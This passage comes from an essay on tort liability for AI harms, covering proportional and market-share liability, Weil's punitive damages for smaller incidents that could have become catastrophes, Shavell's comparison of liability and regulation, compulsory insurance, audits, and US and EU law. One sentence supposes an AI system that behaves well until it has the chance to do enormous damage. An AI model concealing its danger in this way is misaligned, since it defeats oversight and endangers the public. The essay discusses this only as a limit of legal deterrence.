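Proportional liability is a more modest reform that still applies only after harm occurs. Suppose a company carelessly exposes 1,000 people to a chemical that raises their chance of a certain cancer from 10% to 15%. About 150 of them will get the cancer, 50 because of the chemical, but nobody can tell which 50. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the chance that it caused the harm is more than 50%. Each patient can show only a one-in-three chance that the chemical caused their cancer, so under this rule the company pays nothing.

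The 50% threshold can also make a company pay too much. If the chemical had raised the chance to 25%, there would be 250 cancers, and the chemical would have caused 150 of them, or 60%. Every patient could then show that the company was probably responsible, and it would have to pay for all 250.

Under proportional liability, the company pays each patient a share of their loss equal to the chance that it caused the cancer. It pays a third of the cost of 150 cancers in the first case and three-fifths of the cost of 250 in the second, so in both cases its payments equal the harm it did. An AI program that delays treatment for seriously ill patients, some of whom would have died anyway, could raise the same problem.

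A version called market-share liability applies when the victim can't identify which company made the product. California's courts developed it for people whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, and each manufacturer paid according to its share of sales. Some other states adopted the rule for DES, and a few courts extended it to other products, but courts have often rejected it (Abraham 2009). Lior thinks it would suit AI, because a few large companies sell similar systems whose harm may not appear for years.

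Market share alone would be a crude measure of responsibility. If two developers each have half the market, but one's system injures people ten times as often, each would pay half the damages even though the safer system caused only about one injury in 11. The safer developer would have little reason to stay safer. Courts could avoid this by weighting each developer's share by its system's error rate and the danger of its errors, if they had reliable figures.

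### Damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Some harms are too large for any company to pay for. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that would make compensation impossible. A developer has no financial reason to worry about damages beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

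Suppose, for example, that out of 1,000 failures of a certain kind, 999 do $1 million of harm each and one does $100 billion, and that the developer can pay at most $10 billion. After the catastrophe, the developer could not pay the remaining $90 billion. If courts spread that amount over the 999 smaller cases, adding about $90 million to the damages in each, the developer would expect to pay for all the harm it risks.

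Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* calls such cases "near misses", but Weil's proposal requires that someone suffered real harm. An error that hurt nobody would lead to no damages, however close it came to disaster.

The extra damages in the example depend on the one-in-1,000 figure. If the true figure were one in 100,000, they should be about $900,000 instead of $90 million. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability, so the court would find this risk especially hard to price. It would also be making its estimate after an alarming accident, when hindsight is likely to push the estimate up.

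Weil also concedes that the proposal can deter catastrophes only if they are linked to smaller incidents that are more likely to happen first. A system that behaved well until it had the chance to do enormous damage would never produce the smaller incidents. A developer might also learn to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Weil would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the best ways to prevent the smaller harm also reduce the chance of the larger one.

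### Acting before anyone gets hurt

A regulator could order the firm to take the $400,000 precaution, which would work even if the firm couldn't pay damages and nobody could trace injuries to it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on these two problems, on who knows more about the risk, and on what each system costs to run. Liability looks better when companies understand their own risks and can pay for the harm they cause, while regulation looks better when they can't pay or are unlikely to be sued.

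| | Does someone have to get hurt first? | Who has to estimate the risk? | Do injured people get paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | The court | Only if the firm was careless |
| Strict liability | Yes | Only the firm | Yes, if the firm can pay |
| Safety rules and audits | No | The regulator | No |
| A charge on expected harm | No | The regulator | Only if the money goes into a fund |
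| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Yes for damages, no for premiums | The insurer | Yes, up to the limit of the policy |

A charge on expected harm can influence firms too poor to pay damages. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 in assets releases pollution that has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. The firm could not pay $1 million in damages, but it can pay a charge equal to the expected harm of $10,000.

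Audits check a company's conduct without waiting for an accident. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An audit report written before an accident could also help courts, because it is good evidence of what the developer knew and did, unaffected by hindsight. But an audit that checks only whether a developer followed its own procedures won't show whether the procedures work.

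Compulsory insurance can make a firm pay for the risk it creates rather than the harm it happens to cause. Suppose the firm that could pay only $500,000 per injury has to buy cover for the full $2 million. If the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precaution, it can charge a fair premium of $1 million a year without the precaution and $200,000 with it. Taking the precaution then saves the firm $800,000 a year in premiums. If the firm can't afford even the lower premium, it has to stop operating, though its service may have been worth the risk.

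If the insurer can't see the precautions, it has to charge the same premium with or without them, and the firm has no reason to pay for them. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance could then make firms less careful than they would be without insurance. The insurer could base premiums on past injuries instead, but among 1,000 identical firms without the precaution, it would then charge more to the 393 that had an injury last year. Error rates would be a better guide because they depend more on the risk and less on luck. Htin notes that insurers also collect accident data from many firms, so they may notice patterns that a single firm would miss or hide.

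Insurance doesn't solve the problem of uninsurable catastrophes. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines Weil's wider plan, which combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) rejects the view of Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan's main worry is that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers, because what they find could be used against them in court. This is a serious problem because developers are often the only people able to discover those dangers. A regulator who requires tests and sees the results can at least stop a company from benefiting by not looking.

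### Fault, defect and proof in 2026

In the United States, ordinary negligence law still governs most harm from general-purpose AI models because, according to Ramakrishnan, little regulation applies before harm occurs. Courts have begun hearing the first major group of cases, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*. Much of the new legislation on AI liability also responds to harms such as suicides that chatbots allegedly caused.

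*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two gaps in American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model did something close to a deliberate wrong or a crime, or was clearly less safe than people could legitimately expect, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. American product liability law has a similar rule for products that malfunction. The jury would infer carelessness from what the model did, which is reasonable when the developer holds most of the other evidence.

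Htin would go further and presume a developer negligent after any harm it can't explain, unless it shows that it followed a recognised safety standard. Texas's AI act already offers a safe harbour to developers who follow such a standard, for example NIST's risk management framework. This approach protects careful developers from being judged by bad luck, but a developer could complete all the paperwork and still release a system that errs far too often. A court would do better to ask for the system's measured error rate as well.

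The European Union has moved further towards judging the product instead of its maker's care. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, an injured person has to show that a product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product. Htin explains that if an AI system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove how the system caused the harm, the court must presume the causal link, and the developer then has to rebut it. The victim still has to show that the link is likely.

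In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to cover claims based on fault, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025, according to *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025). Those claims therefore still depend on national law. In Germany, a company is liable for harm done by its staff or its AI systems only if the company itself was at fault, for instance because it supervised them badly. It has to take only precautions that are "possible" and "reasonable". French law is stricter. A person hurt by the same AI error could therefore win in one country and lose in the other. In either country, the man who jumped clear of the train would probably have nothing to claim for.
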